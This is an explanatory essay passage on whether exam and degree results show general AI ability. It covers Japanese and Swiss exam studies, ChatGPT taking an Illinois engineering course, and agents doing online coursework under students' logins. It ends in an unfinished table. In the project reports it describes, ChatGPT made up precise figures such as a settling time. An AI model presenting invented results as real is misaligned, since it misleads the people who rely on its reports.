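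The scores mostly support her claim. The robot's best subject in the national test was the one where a large store of facts helps most, and it was slightly below average in Japanese, where students have to understand passages they haven't seen before. Her claim is less convincing for the written mathematics paper, where the program interpreted the questions by itself, at least well enough to solve four of them. This is a narrow kind of reading, since the program couldn't have followed a short story, but it is more than searching for keywords.

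Exams can also pass people who haven't understood the material. Arai concluded that if a machine that couldn't read beat most students, perhaps many of the students couldn't read very well either. According to the profile *AI Outperforms Students at Reading*, she went on to develop a reading test to identify pupils who don't understand their textbooks.

Univ Journal reports that a newer language-processing method raised the robot's written English score to 185 out of 200 in 2019, although the University of Tokyo's written exam still seemed too hard for it. By 2023, according to ACM's show notes, Arai thought her robot would pass if it were combined with ChatGPT.

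### GPT-4 and fifty courses in Lausanne

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of language models on a university's own questions. Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, collected 5,579 questions in English and French from the exams, assignments and exercises of 50 of its courses. These covered between a third and two-thirds of the required courses in nine programmes. About 62 percent of the questions were multiple-choice.

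The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4. They put each question to the models in eight ways, such as asking for the answer directly, asking for the reasoning first, or having the model criticise its own answer. They then took the most common of the eight answers, as a student who knew nothing about the subject might do. GPT-4 was right 65.8 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 52.2 percent.

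Whether GPT-4 would have passed depends heavily on the pass mark. On multiple-choice questions, it scored at least 50 percent in 89 percent of the courses, but at least 70 percent in only 38 percent. In the physics bachelor's programme, it would have passed every tested course at a pass mark of 50 percent, and a third of them at 70 percent.

The announcement, EPFL's *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), led with a higher figure, that such systems can answer up to 85 percent of the questions correctly. This is the share of questions that GPT-4 got right in at least one of its eight attempts. It is a poor measure of the model's knowledge, because a real candidate hands in only one answer and extra attempts leave more room for luck. Someone who guesses at random eight times on a question with four options will be right at least once 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). GPT-4's eight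 answers weren't independent guesses, so luck helped it less than that.

The study's design also limits what it can show about a degree:

- It had no questions with diagrams, figures or graphs. About 57 percent of the material the researchers first collected didn't qualify for the final set.
- It had no laboratory work or projects, which count towards the final grade in many EPFL courses.
- Wrong answers cost nothing, although some of the real exams deduct marks for them.
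- GPT-4 itself marked the written answers. On a sample that teaching staff also marked, its average was only 2.75 percentage points more generous than theirs, but in one course the two differed by 26 points.

Borges and colleagues were mainly worried about students cheating, and their results gave them reason to worry. As evidence about the college student test, the results show that a 2023 model could get low passing grades on the text-only part of many courses. The model did worst on mathematical derivations and long calculations, including some problems that students handled fairly well.

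### The University of Tokyo's exam in 2026

Three years later, models of the same general type outscored every human applicant to the University of Tokyo. LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, gave several of these models that spring's entrance exams as scanned images, and teachers from the cram school Kawaijuku marked the written answers. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam. The best successful applicant to the medical track, the hardest in the country to enter, scored 453. On the humanities exam, the model scored 452 and the best applicant scored 434. The model also came top in law and medicine at Kyoto University.

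Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was close behind with 496 on the science exam, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. The result is therefore less likely to depend on something specific to one company's model.

ChatGPT's exam results improved very quickly. In 2024 GPT-4 failed all the University of Tokyo's exams. Kyodo News reports that OpenAI's o1 model cleared the pass mark in 2025, but Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) quotes a company official as saying that ChatGPT was still outside the passing range that year. In mathematics for science applicants, ChatGPT went from 38 points out of 120 in 2025 to full marks in 2026. bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* reports that its score on the national test, in subjects that Tokyo applicants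 typically take, rose from 66 percent in 2024 to 91 percent in 2025 and 97 percent in 2026. Its weakest subject was Japanese, at 90 percent, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*.

A machine met the Todai Robot Project's final target about four or five years late, but its result is much stronger evidence of generality than a pass by NII's robot would have been. GPT-5.2 is one model that answered the papers in every subject, whereas NII's robot needed a separate team for each. GPT-5.2's developers had also built it for many kinds of work besides Japanese entrance exams.

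The exception was essay-style questions in subjects such as world history, on which the model got only 25 percent. People find these questions hard too. On the 2016 mock paper, the average student got 8.1 of the 40 marks for written answers in world history, or 20 percent, though successful applicants presumably do much better. The model made up for these lost marks elsewhere, so the weakness doesn't show in its total score.

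Entrance exams test what people know before they start university. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI reports scores of 92.4 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 93.2 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro. These models are about a year old, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is considerably more capable. A current model would almost certainly pass far more of EPFL's written exams than GPT-4 did.

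### What examiners take for granted

A high mark on a university exam is good evidence that a human candidate has learned the subject. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, calls the same inference "altogether unreliable" for an AI system. This is because university exams, like the vocational exams in the employment test, leave out whatever examiners can assume a person knows or can do.

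Davis describes a program that might correctly explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, a question from a New York school exam, yet lack the common sense to say whether anyone can fold a watermelon. No examiner would ask a 14-year-old about the watermelon, because every 14-year-old knows the answer. The iron question is harder for people, so a student who can answer it can be trusted to answer the other. This inference may not hold for a machine, because questions that are easy for people may be hard for it.

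Exams also rarely reward a candidate for admitting ignorance. EPFL's marking did not penalise wrong answers, so guessing was the best policy. Guessing is dangerous in engineering, and an employer would want to know whether a new graduate can tell when to look something up. Davis also worries about rare but grotesque errors. A system might make one such error in every thousand answers, which would barely affect its mark in a 50-question exam but could be disastrous in a hospital.

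Another danger is that a program finds a shortcut the examiners didn't notice. Davis describes a large set of sentence pairs in which a program had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Programs did fairly well, and researchers took this as progress in understanding language. It then turned out that a program could often get the answer without looking at the first sentence, because the workers who wrote the pairs had tended, for example, to produce a contradiction by adding a "not". A human candidate might spot a trick like that, but would rarely pass a whole exam by using it.

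Some of Davis's evidence is dated. He was writing about GPT-3 and other systems from around 2020, and he gave the example of a program that translates into French but can't answer a question in French. Such extreme specialisation is hard to find in a model that can do chemistry, law entrance papers and English composition from scanned pages of Japanese. His argument still holds without those failures, because passing an exam doesn't establish that a model has the abilities the exam leaves out, even if newer models do have them.

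### Old papers and new ones

Companies train language models on text from the web, including old exams and their solutions. A model may therefore recall an answer that it appears to work out. EPFL's questions came from previous years, and GPQA's have been public since 2023, so recall may have raised the scores on both.

The 2026 University of Tokyo entrance exams largely answer the concern that the model had already seen the solutions. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 by December 2025, and the university set its papers the following spring, so the model could only have seen the solutions if LifePrompt had let it search the web. The mathematics paper is the best evidence because it was widely considered difficult that year (Sankei Human Learning, *Weekly News Digest*, 2026) and the model still got everything right.

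Satoshi Kurihara, who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News that AI excels at absorbing existing data, and that a high score is as natural for it as fast arithmetic is for a calculator. This doesn't seem quite fair to the mathematics result. The model had to work out which calculations to do, which a calculator can't, and the problems were new, so it couldn't have absorbed the answers. But new questions can still be of familiar types. The university has been setting exams for decades, and a model trained on the old ones has been exposed to similar questions, as have students who prepared at a good cram school.

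New questions also don't meet Davis's objection, because the examiners who write them take the same things for granted. GPT-5.2 outscored Japan's best medical applicant, yet a model from the same family failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. An 18-year-old with the top score in Japan would probably fail most of those projects too, since she has never used architectural software, but her exam result gives a university good reason to think she could learn to. Somebody would have to check separately whether a machine could.

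Examiners could test some of what they now assume. They could follow each written answer with an oral exam, reword questions in ways that wouldn't trouble a student, include a few unexpected questions, and give marks for "I don't know". These changes would make an exam a better test of a machine, though they would take more time. They still wouldn't test whether the machine can learn a subject over a term, which is most of what students go to university to do.

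## AI systems taking whole courses and enrolling as students

Stricter readings of Goertzel's test require a machine to complete whole courses or a degree. In an autumn 2024 trial, ChatGPT earned a B for the work of an engineering course. Since then, students have begun having AI agents take entire online courses for them, and an art school in Vienna and another in Shanghai have each admitted a machine as a student. Neither machine would normally graduate before 2029.

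### The work of one engineering course

In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) of the University of Illinois tested how a student would do if they pasted every question into ChatGPT and handed in whatever came out. The course was Aerospace Control Systems, which is compulsory for third-year students and covers the mathematics and software that keep aircraft and spacecraft steady. The researchers gave the free version of ChatGPT about 115 pieces of work, including 92 homework questions, two midterm exams, three programming projects and a final exam.

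| Part of the course | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

Both totals are a B. The scores are consistent with weights of 50 percent for exams, 30 percent for projects and 20 percent for homework. With those weights, exams put ChatGPT about 2.5 points ahead of the class, projects put it 5 points behind, and homework made almost no difference.

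For the projects, students had to program a working controller and write a technical report on it. ChatGPT's code did the basic job, but it handled errors badly and its parts didn't work well together. The reports described methods and results fairly well but justified the design poorly. They also contained advanced ideas from outside the course and precise figures that ChatGPT had made up. Puthumanaillam and colleagues give the example of a report that says the controller settles in 2.3 seconds.

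The score of 82.24 percent also required more human help than the "lazy student" of the title would give. The researchers picked out the relevant lecture notes for each question and pasted them in first. On homework, they told ChatGPT when the grading system had marked an answer wrong and let it try again. Without this help, given only a screenshot and one attempt, ChatGPT still scored between 82 and 94 percent on each type of homework and exam question.

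Earlier versions of ChatGPT did much worse on similar material. In *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024), ChatGPT earned 60.6 percent, a D, in one electrical-engineering course and between 24 and 33.3 percent on the three exams in another. The courses and teachers were different, so the comparison is rough. ChatGPT's low project score at Illinois is probably also out of date, because AI models have become far better at programming since 2024.

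### Invented students at Reading

In summer 2023, the University of Reading in England tested whether its markers would notice exam answers written by a machine. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes how the university set up accounts for 33 invented psychology students. The researchers submitted GPT-4's answers under those names to the online exams of five modules, without editing the content. Real students took the same exams at home, with 2.5 hours for short answers or 8 hours for an essay.

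The markers, who didn't know about the study, flagged only 4 of the 63 submissions as suspicious, and two of those flags mentioned AI. The AI submissions scored on average about 5 percentage points higher than real students' work, or half the distance between one British degree class and the next. In the final-year module, however, GPT-4's three essays ranked near the bottom. It may have done worse because the work was more abstract, but three essays are too few to tell.

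Some of the real students had probably used ChatGPT too, so the study may partly compare GPT-4's answers with other GPT-4 answers. It is also evidence about exams more than courses, because the invented students attended no classes and did no other work. The low detection rate matters a great deal to universities but very little to the college test, because Goertzel's robot doesn't have to pass for a human. The college test therefore avoids the deception that Hayes and Ford disliked in Turing's test.

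### Agents that log in as the student

At both universities, people gave the model the questions and handed in its answers. Agents can now do both steps themselves. By November 2025, teachers at California's community colleges were reporting that agents could log in to Canvas, a widely used course platform, with a student's password. According to California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), the agents can read the course materials, complete quizzes and assignments, and post in discussions. They often appear to Canvas as an ordinary browser such as Chrome.

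These agents are cheap. Mills's *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* noted that the AI company Perplexity had made its Comet browser, which includes an agent, free for students, while ChatGPT's agent cost $20 a month. By August 2026, some American students were handing over entire online courses to agents, according to IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. The agents watched the lecture videos, wrote the papers and joined discussions under the student's name.

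It is harder to establish how far an agent gets without help. The best-known product, Einstein, appeared in February 2026. 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* lists its developer's promises, which included attending lectures, writing papers and taking tests. Watkins, in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, thought it was probably a hastily written layer on top of OpenClaw, an existing agent, and couldn't tell whether it was a hoax. The site soon closed, so Einstein is evidence of what its developer thought students would buy rather than of what agents can do.

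The evidence is better for single assignments. In *Agentic AI*, a physics instructor describes telling an agent to read the guidelines and marking scheme for a research paper in his own Canvas course and then submit one. The agent submitted what he called a "nice paper", with five journal references that he verified. An MIT committee (2026) that looked at teaching across the university found that AI can give reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", as quoted by Higher Ed Dive. According to The Verge's *Ai agents cheating school students*, reporters who tried several agents found that they worked, though slowly.

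Tests of agents on Canvas tend to leave out the parts where students interact with other people. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) takes its Canvas tasks from the platform's student guide, but excludes anything that involves Zoom, a webcam or the chat feature. It also clarifies ambiguous instructions, which a real student would have to work out. A trial in which an agent took a complete course alone, with published marks for each part, would be much more convincing than teachers' reports.

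Still, an agent doesn't have to be very reliable to pass a course. One bad step can ruin a robot's attempt to make coffee, but a student who misses a quiz loses only a few marks. If all graded work counts equally, an agent that submits 90 percent of it and averages 90 percent on what it submits will finish with 81 percent, nearly the score for which ChatGPT received a B.

### How universities and companies have responded

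Canvas's owner, Instructure, sent Einstein's developer a cease-and-desist letter, and he took the website down, according to an Inside Higher Ed report excerpted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in wind part 272* (2026). General-purpose agents are harder to stop because they also have many legitimate uses. IT之家 reports that the AI companies have not blocked their models from course platforms and have ignored teachers' requests that agents identify themselves there. Perplexity argued that identifying agents would put students' privacy and safety at risk. That argument is hard to take seriously because, as The Verge reports, the company ran advertisements telling students that its browser could take their quizzes.

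Universities can't rely on detection either. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* warns its teachers that an agent's activity is currently undetectable in any course platform, and the MIT committee calls software for detecting AI-written text "quite unreliable". Many of the responses so far involve watching students more closely. Princeton has ended a tradition of unsupervised exams that was more than a century old. A professor at Brown University caught cheats by comparing their midterms with finals taken in person, according to This Week in Startups' *Zuck’s AI manifesto is a data center PR masterclass* (2026). Ma (2025), in *Colleges should go ‘medieval’ on students to beat AI cheating*, reports that Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, wants more oral teaching and examining. But an academic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’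 spotlights chatbot concerns* feared that a forced return to such exams would destroy trust between students and teachers.

These measures show little about the AI's limits because they test the students' own knowledge. The Brown students did badly in person because they hadn't learned the material. The model that took their midterms might well have passed the final too, since a similar model outscored every human applicant to the University of Tokyo.

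A machine could also do all the work for a degree without anyone announcing it, because the university would award the degree to the student who owned the account, and that student would have good reason to keep quiet. Agents that can do most of an online course have been widely available for only a little over a year, so none could have completed a four-year degree at the normal pace.

### Flynn in Vienna

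Flynn, an AI system that its creators present as a student, applied openly to the digital art programme at the University of Applied Arts Vienna in early 2025. *This AI successfully applied to become an art student* (Min, 2025) reports that Flynn submitted a portfolio, had an admissions interview and took an aptitude test. The department head, Liz Haas, told Min that no written rule required students to be human "because nobody gave that a thought".

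Flynn's creators, Chiara Kristler and Marcin Ratajczyk, are students at the same university. They built it from existing tools. A language model writes Flynn's words, a voice program speaks them, an image generator makes its art, and a database stores its memories. Somebody has to set it up on a laptop or tablet for every class. It listens throughout but speaks only when prompted, because its creators worried that it would talk over people. It began attending some classes in March 2025 and was due to enrol officially that autumn.

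Staff said that Flynn would receive grades like any other student and could in theory earn a diploma. But Wu (2025) reports in *Meet Flynn* that Kristler and Ratajczyk curate its images and adjust the instructions and preferences in its memory. The grades therefore depend partly on their taste. If a system produces 50 pictures and an art student chooses the best one to hand in, a good mark may reflect the student's taste more than the system's ability.

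The university isn't a neutral judge of Flynn either. One lecturer called Flynn's art an "ongoing performance", and the department's website presents Malpractice's *Flynn's Memory Diary* as a work of art. That is a good reason for an art school to admit Flynn, but it has little to do with whether Flynn is intelligent. The programme requires no formal education from applicants and takes four years, according to University of Applied Arts Vienna's *BA & MFA in Digital Arts with UBERMORGEN* (2024), so Flynn would normally finish in 2029.

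### Xueba 01 in Shanghai

Xueba 01, a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall, is closer to the robot Goertzel imagined. The University of Shanghai for Science and Technology developed it with DroidUp Robotics, according to Zhang's *China’s first robot accepted into drama and film studies PhD programme*. The Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted it as a doctoral student in July 2025. The admission ceremony took place at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to Wang's *Humanoid robot enrolls in doctoral drama program* (2025). The robot received a virtual student card for a full-time, four-year programme that was to start that September (MustShareNews' *China’s first robot doctorate student* (2025)).

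The robot is supposed to learn the movements and performance techniques of traditional Chinese opera. Xinhua's *China's first robot PhD student embarks on artistic AI journey* (2025) reports that it could already "sing" pieces from three kinds of opera but moved without much grace. To improve its movement, its engineers record professional performers with motion-capture equipment and turn the recordings into training data. A supervisor at the academy explains a character's background and feelings to the robot, which then suggests how to perform the part.

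Learning from the supervisor's explanations is fairly close to what a human student does, but learning from the recordings is more like the training of household robots, because engineers collect the examples and prepare them for the machine. The robot's other supervisor, Li Qingdu, has an interest in its success because he directs an institute at the university that developed it. Xinhua describes the training in some detail but mentions no exams or thesis.

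Goertzel's test relies on a university that has no stake in the machine and applies its usual standards to it. The creators of the machine in Vienna study at the university that will grade it, and one of the developers of the machine in Shanghai helps to supervise it. If either machine receives a degree, an outside examiner would have to check how much of the work people did for it.

### Laboratories, group work and oral exams

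What the machine has to do depends heavily on the degree. A chemistry student spends hours in the laboratory with glassware and unfamiliar instruments. This would probably be too much for today's robots, since π0.7 needed coaching to use an unfamiliar air fryer. A student taking history online may never need a body. Goertzel specified neither the subject nor the kind of university, so a team could choose a degree with no practical work.

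Attending in person adds little to the test. Flynn hears lectures through a laptop on a desk, and a robot that walked into the room would learn no more from them. Finding the right building after a late timetable change would test a robot better, but it is a small part of being a student.

Group work is harder to judge. Posting in an online discussion requires little commitment, while partners on a term-long project depend on one another for weeks and soon notice if one of them doesn't do their share. Wu reports that one student in Vienna uses Flynn as a therapist and another has tried to make it fall in love. This shows that people will talk to Flynn, but it doesn't show that they can work with it. The classroom test that Adams and colleagues proposed would check this by asking the other students about the machine.

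Oral exams should be easier for a current model, since it knows a great deal and can speak. But the examiner could test more than a written paper does by asking where a number came from. ChatGPT's report on the Illinois project contained precise values it had no basis for, and a few questions about them would have shown whether it could recognise and correct the mistake.

### Knowing a syllabus and learning it

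The length of a degree is the hardest part of the test to replace. A student meets unfamiliar material in the first year and needs it again in the third, after a dozen other courses. Learning over this length of time comes closest to what Goertzel wanted the test to show, because he and his colleagues thought that a general system had to take on new tasks without reprogramming. A degree is good evidence that a person can learn in this way, since people have to be taught subjects such as control theory.

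Language models, by contrast, arrive at the first lecture having already trained on much of what the course will teach. The Illinois trial gives a rough idea of how little was left for ChatGPT to learn. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested it with and without the lecture notes, allowing it several attempts in both cases. One way to measure the benefit of the notes is to ask how many of the missing marks they recovered:

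share recovered = (score with notes − score without) / (100 − score without)

The notes raised the score on multiple-choice homework questions with one right answer from 94.8 to 96.5 percent, recovering about a third of the missing marks. They raised the score on the written part of the final exam from 84.6 to 86.5 percent, recovering about 12 percent of the missing marks. On the project code, where ChatGPT had the most room to improve, they recovered only 2 percent of the missing marks. No type of work improved by as much as 2 percentage points.

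ChatGPT would have got its B almost as easily without the course, so the grade is no evidence either way of whether it could learn. A professor who enrolled in her own first-year course would get top marks and learn nothing, though she is capable of learning.

One result from Illinois suggests that the 2024 version of ChatGPT was a poor learner. The written part of the final exam was mostly midterm problems with small changes. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the midterm solutions, which the students also had, its score hardly changed, and it still lost more than a tenth of the marks. Most people with a worked solution to nearly the same problem would do better. Newer models are probably better at using such examples, but passing a course in a subject they already know wouldn't show that.

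To measure learning directly, examiners could teach the machine an invented language or legal code and test it before the first class, at the end of the term, and again three years later, after it had taken many other courses. The improvement over the term would show how much the machine had learned, and the last exam would show how much it had retained.

A model's training doesn't usually continue while people use it, so a machine student would need another way to remember its first year. Flynn's database is one attempt. Looking things up in stored notes seems acceptable, since human students do it too, but the machine would have to find the right note without being told it needed one, and apply it to a problem that looked different. People also couldn't be allowed to edit the notes, as Flynn's creators do.

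The examiners would also need a rule about upgrades. AI companies often replace their models, so a machine student might run on several over four years. If Flynn's creators swapped in a better language model before Flynn's third year, its marks could jump even if it had learned nothing in class. The fairest rule would be to keep the same model throughout and let it change only through what it encounters as a student. Human students forget a lot in three years, so the machine's last score should be compared with its classmates' scores on the same exam, not with full marks.

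## How well the tests separate narrow from general ability

The coffee, furniture, employment and college tests are all designed so that only a general system should pass. No machine has completed any of the four as originally proposed, so most of the evidence about them comes from attempts at weaker versions.

| Test | What the machine has to do | How a narrow system could pass | How a general system could fail | Who judges | Run as written? |
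|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Make coffee in a stranger's home with whatever is there | Training on a huge range of kitchens and coffee machines | It has no body, or clumsy hands | Nobody named, though the householder is the obvious choice | No |
| Flat-pack furniture | Build furniture from instructions and explain what it did | Code or demonstrations prepared for that product | It can't grip or lift the parts | Nobody named | No |
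| Employment | Do the jobs people are paid for, acceptably | A separate specialist for each job | It has no body, or the list is too long for any one learner | Nobody named | No, only samples of desk work |
| College | Enrol, take classes as humans do and graduate | It trained on the syllabus beforehand, or people do part of the work | It can't do laboratory work, or no university admits it | The university | Begun in Vienna and Shanghai, by people with a stake in the result |

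### What a pass or a failure is worth

A single number, the likelihood ratio, expresses how strongly a pass points to general ability:

likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass | general) / P(pass | narrow)

The ratio for a pass, P(pass | general) / P(pass | narrow), is the probability that a general system passes divided by the probability that a narrow one does. Multiplying the odds that a system is general before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it passes. If the system fails, the odds are instead multiplied by (1 − P(pass | general)) / (1 − P(pass | narrow)).

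Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a certain system is general, which is odds of 1 to 9. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented case | P(pass \| general) | P(pass \| narrow) | Chance it is general after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut, and every system has a suitable body | 0.80 | 0.01 | 90% | 2% |
| Somebody has found a shortcut | 0.80 | 0.60 | 13% | 5% |
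| No shortcut, but only a fifth of general systems have a body | 0.16 | 0.01 | 64% | 9% |

In the first case the ratio is 80, so a pass raises the chance that a system is general from 10 to about 90 percent. The shortcut leaves general systems as capable as before but lets narrow systems pass too. The ratio falls to 1.33, and a pass then raises the chance only from 10 to 13 percent.

When most general systems would fail a test, a pass is still good evidence of general ability, but a failure is very weak evidence against it. An AI model known to have no body is certain to fail the coffee test whether or not it is general, so the likelihood ratio for that failure is exactly 1 and the result is no evidence either way.

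The denominator of the ratio, the chance that a narrow system passes, is easy to get wrong. It should cover only systems whose makers set out to pass the test, as IBM did with chess, and there will be more of those once a test is famous. Including systems that would never take the coffee test and have no chance of passing it, such as spam filters, makes the denominator too small.

When Hall reported on the 2009 workshop for the Foresight Institute, he thought AI was getting close to the point where engineers could build any well-specified human skill, given enough talent and money. The coffee test needs tighter rules before anyone can run it fairly, but if Hall was right, each added rule brings the test closer to the kind of skill that engineers could build.

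*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, not just difficult or distant. Anyone who accepts this starts from odds of zero, which are still zero after being multiplied by a ratio of 80, and so must treat every pass as a false pass. The disagreement then has to be about theory. The essay responds to the main theoretical argument against its position, which is that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do anything a brain does.

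### The belief that there was no cheaper route

AI researchers informally call a task "AI-complete" if they think solving it would take general intelligence. Computer vision was once a standard example. Similarly, the philosopher Daniel Dennett believed that nothing could pass Turing's test fairly without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

The practical tests also depend on the belief that a machine is unlikely to pass them without general ability. Hall thought that programming a robot for every kitchen would cost too much. Ortiz could imagine only one way to cheat on the furniture test. Goertzel presumably thought that a machine would have to learn the material in its courses to pass them. Nilsson was more careful, but anyone who treats a high score on his test as proof of generality also has to believe that nobody would build the same abilities separately for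 each job.

These arguments are fairly convincing for programs that people write by hand, but none of them covers networks trained on a large part of the web or on thousands of hours of people doing chores. Such training has since produced most of the impressive results on weaker versions of the tests. If it is a shortcut, those results are false passes, but if it is a way of acquiring general ability, the tests are working as intended.

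### The case that training on huge datasets is a shortcut

The AI researcher François Chollet gave the best-known version of this argument in 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises him as arguing that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data even if the system has no general capacity to reason. Chollet would instead measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had.

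Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, puts a similar idea in mathematical terms. If S(t) is a system's skill at time t, then the rate at which that skill grows, S′(t), is closer than S(t) to what people mean by intelligence. Measuring S(t) alone is good enough for humans because everyone starts from roughly the same place, so whoever knows more at 20 has probably learned faster. Computer programs start with different levels of skill, and one may score highly on the day it is installed and never improve.

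Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more recent attack in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that language models produce ever better statistical approximations of intelligent behaviour, and that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen, yet nobody concluded that the birds could reason flexibly about people.

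A difference in process doesn't prove much on its own, since a general system might also work quite unlike a brain. The difference matters if it predicts failures elsewhere, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues give an example. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdict, so a test that scored only the verdicts would have missed how they differed. Where the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models gave confident answers.

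### The case that it produces general ability

In a 2023 paper called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued that GPT-4 showed signs of general intelligence because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law without having been engineered separately for each.

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in 2026 that current models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they rely on increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, from ordinary conversation to olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, rather than on a single definitive test. They say we judge people the same way, which is a fair point about consistency, since we don't inspect a colleague's brain before deciding that she is intelligent.

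The π0.7 paper makes a related argument, that generalisation consists of remixing old skills. Hall's account of the 2009 workshop is compatible with this view. He admitted that nobody knew whether intelligence rests on a few powerful principles or is "a huge kludge of random techniques". If human intelligence is such a kludge, finding one in a machine is no reason to deny that the machine has general intelligence.

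### Looking at the next task

Those who think training builds general ability expect each new task to take developers less work than the last, while those who think training is only a shortcut expect the work to stay about the same. In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues recommend measuring the extra knowledge, training or re-engineering that a new task requires. They warn that evaluations usually record only how a system behaves and ignore what went into it.

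By that standard the answer differs from test to test:

- **Furniture:** training looks like a shortcut. A robot model that was good at housework failed every simulated assembly until it had demonstrations of the particular products.
- **Coffee:** the evidence is mixed. Varied recordings help a robot with chores it has never practised, which is what a general skill would look like, but so far only within housework.
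- **College:** training on text is a shortcut past the learning that the degree should demonstrate, because the model arrives already knowing the syllabus. It is not a shortcut to breadth, since one model does well in law, chemistry and mathematics.
- **Employment:** the case for general ability is best here. A single language model can take on work in many trades with no new engineering, though nobody has properly tested whether it learns on the job as an employee does.

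A language model doesn't fit clearly into either of the categories that the likelihood ratio compares, narrow and general. It clearly isn't narrow in the way Deep Blue was, and calling it narrow because it learned from a lot of text would make the word too broad to be useful. It is still uncertain whether a language model can keep learning after its training ends, and only the college and employment tests come close to measuring that.

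### Muehlhauser's order, checked

In the 2013 article for MIRI, Muehlhauser expected the tests to get harder in the order Turing, coffee, college, employment. Read strictly, his prediction is still unsettled, because nobody ever won the $100,000 Loebner Prize and no machine has a degree. A robot could well pass the short coffee test before either of the two machine students graduates.

Most people would accept looser readings, in which a convincing typed conversation counts for Turing's test and doing the coursework counts for college. On those readings Turing's test and coursework have fallen, and coffee and employment have not. Four tests make six pairs:

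- Muehlhauser was right that Turing's test would fall before coffee, that it would fall before employment, and that college would fall before employment.
- He was wrong that coffee would fall before college.
- Conversation and coursework fell too close together to say which came first, and neither coffee nor employment has fallen yet.

Three out of four are right, but random guessing would get two on average, so this is weak evidence for the order. The one error is the most informative result because it concerns a pair that he seems to have ranked by how hard the tasks are for people.

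### Moravec's observation

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of reversal, now called Moravec's paradox, in 1988. In a passage quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform as well as adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but much harder, and perhaps impossible, to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old.

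His explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made us so good at both that we don't notice the difficulty. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and he argued that it seems hard because we are bad at it, not because it is especially difficult.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this explanation is roughly right but needs correcting. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, by his estimate, while recording the connections in a brain would take around 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have written our skills directly into the genes, but it could improve the way the brain learns skills that are both ancient and important for survival. Machines lack those refined learning methods, so they need far more data to reach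 the same level. Enormous quantities of language data already exist, but somebody usually has to record the data for handling objects.

Erdil also explains why our intuitions about difficulty mislead us. We tend to call a task easy, like walking, if nearly everyone does it about equally well, and hard, like research mathematics, if the best people are far better than the rest. But a small spread may just mean that evolution has already optimized the ability in nearly everyone. He predicted that software engineering and the abstract parts of research would be automated before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, which fits the state of Nilsson's 22 jobs in late 2026.

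AI as Normal Technology questions whether the pattern exists, arguing that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, because they are boring, and avoid the many that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, because they seem hopeless. The remaining tasks are easy for one side and hard for the other, so the selection itself produces a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for computers. The essay also notes that computer vision was a favourite example of the paradox until performance rose sharply around 2012.

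This is a good objection to using the paradox as a law. It also applies to the practical tests, because the people who chose them were looking for things that humans could do and machines couldn't. But the idea of a single scale of difficulty still fails, because one clear reversal is enough to show that a human ranking of difficulty can't be trusted for machines.

The same essay suggests another distinction that may matter as much as the one between thinking and moving. Computers do well in closed domains, where the rules and materials are fixed, and worse in open ones. Results from all four combinations are available:

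| | Closed task | Open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
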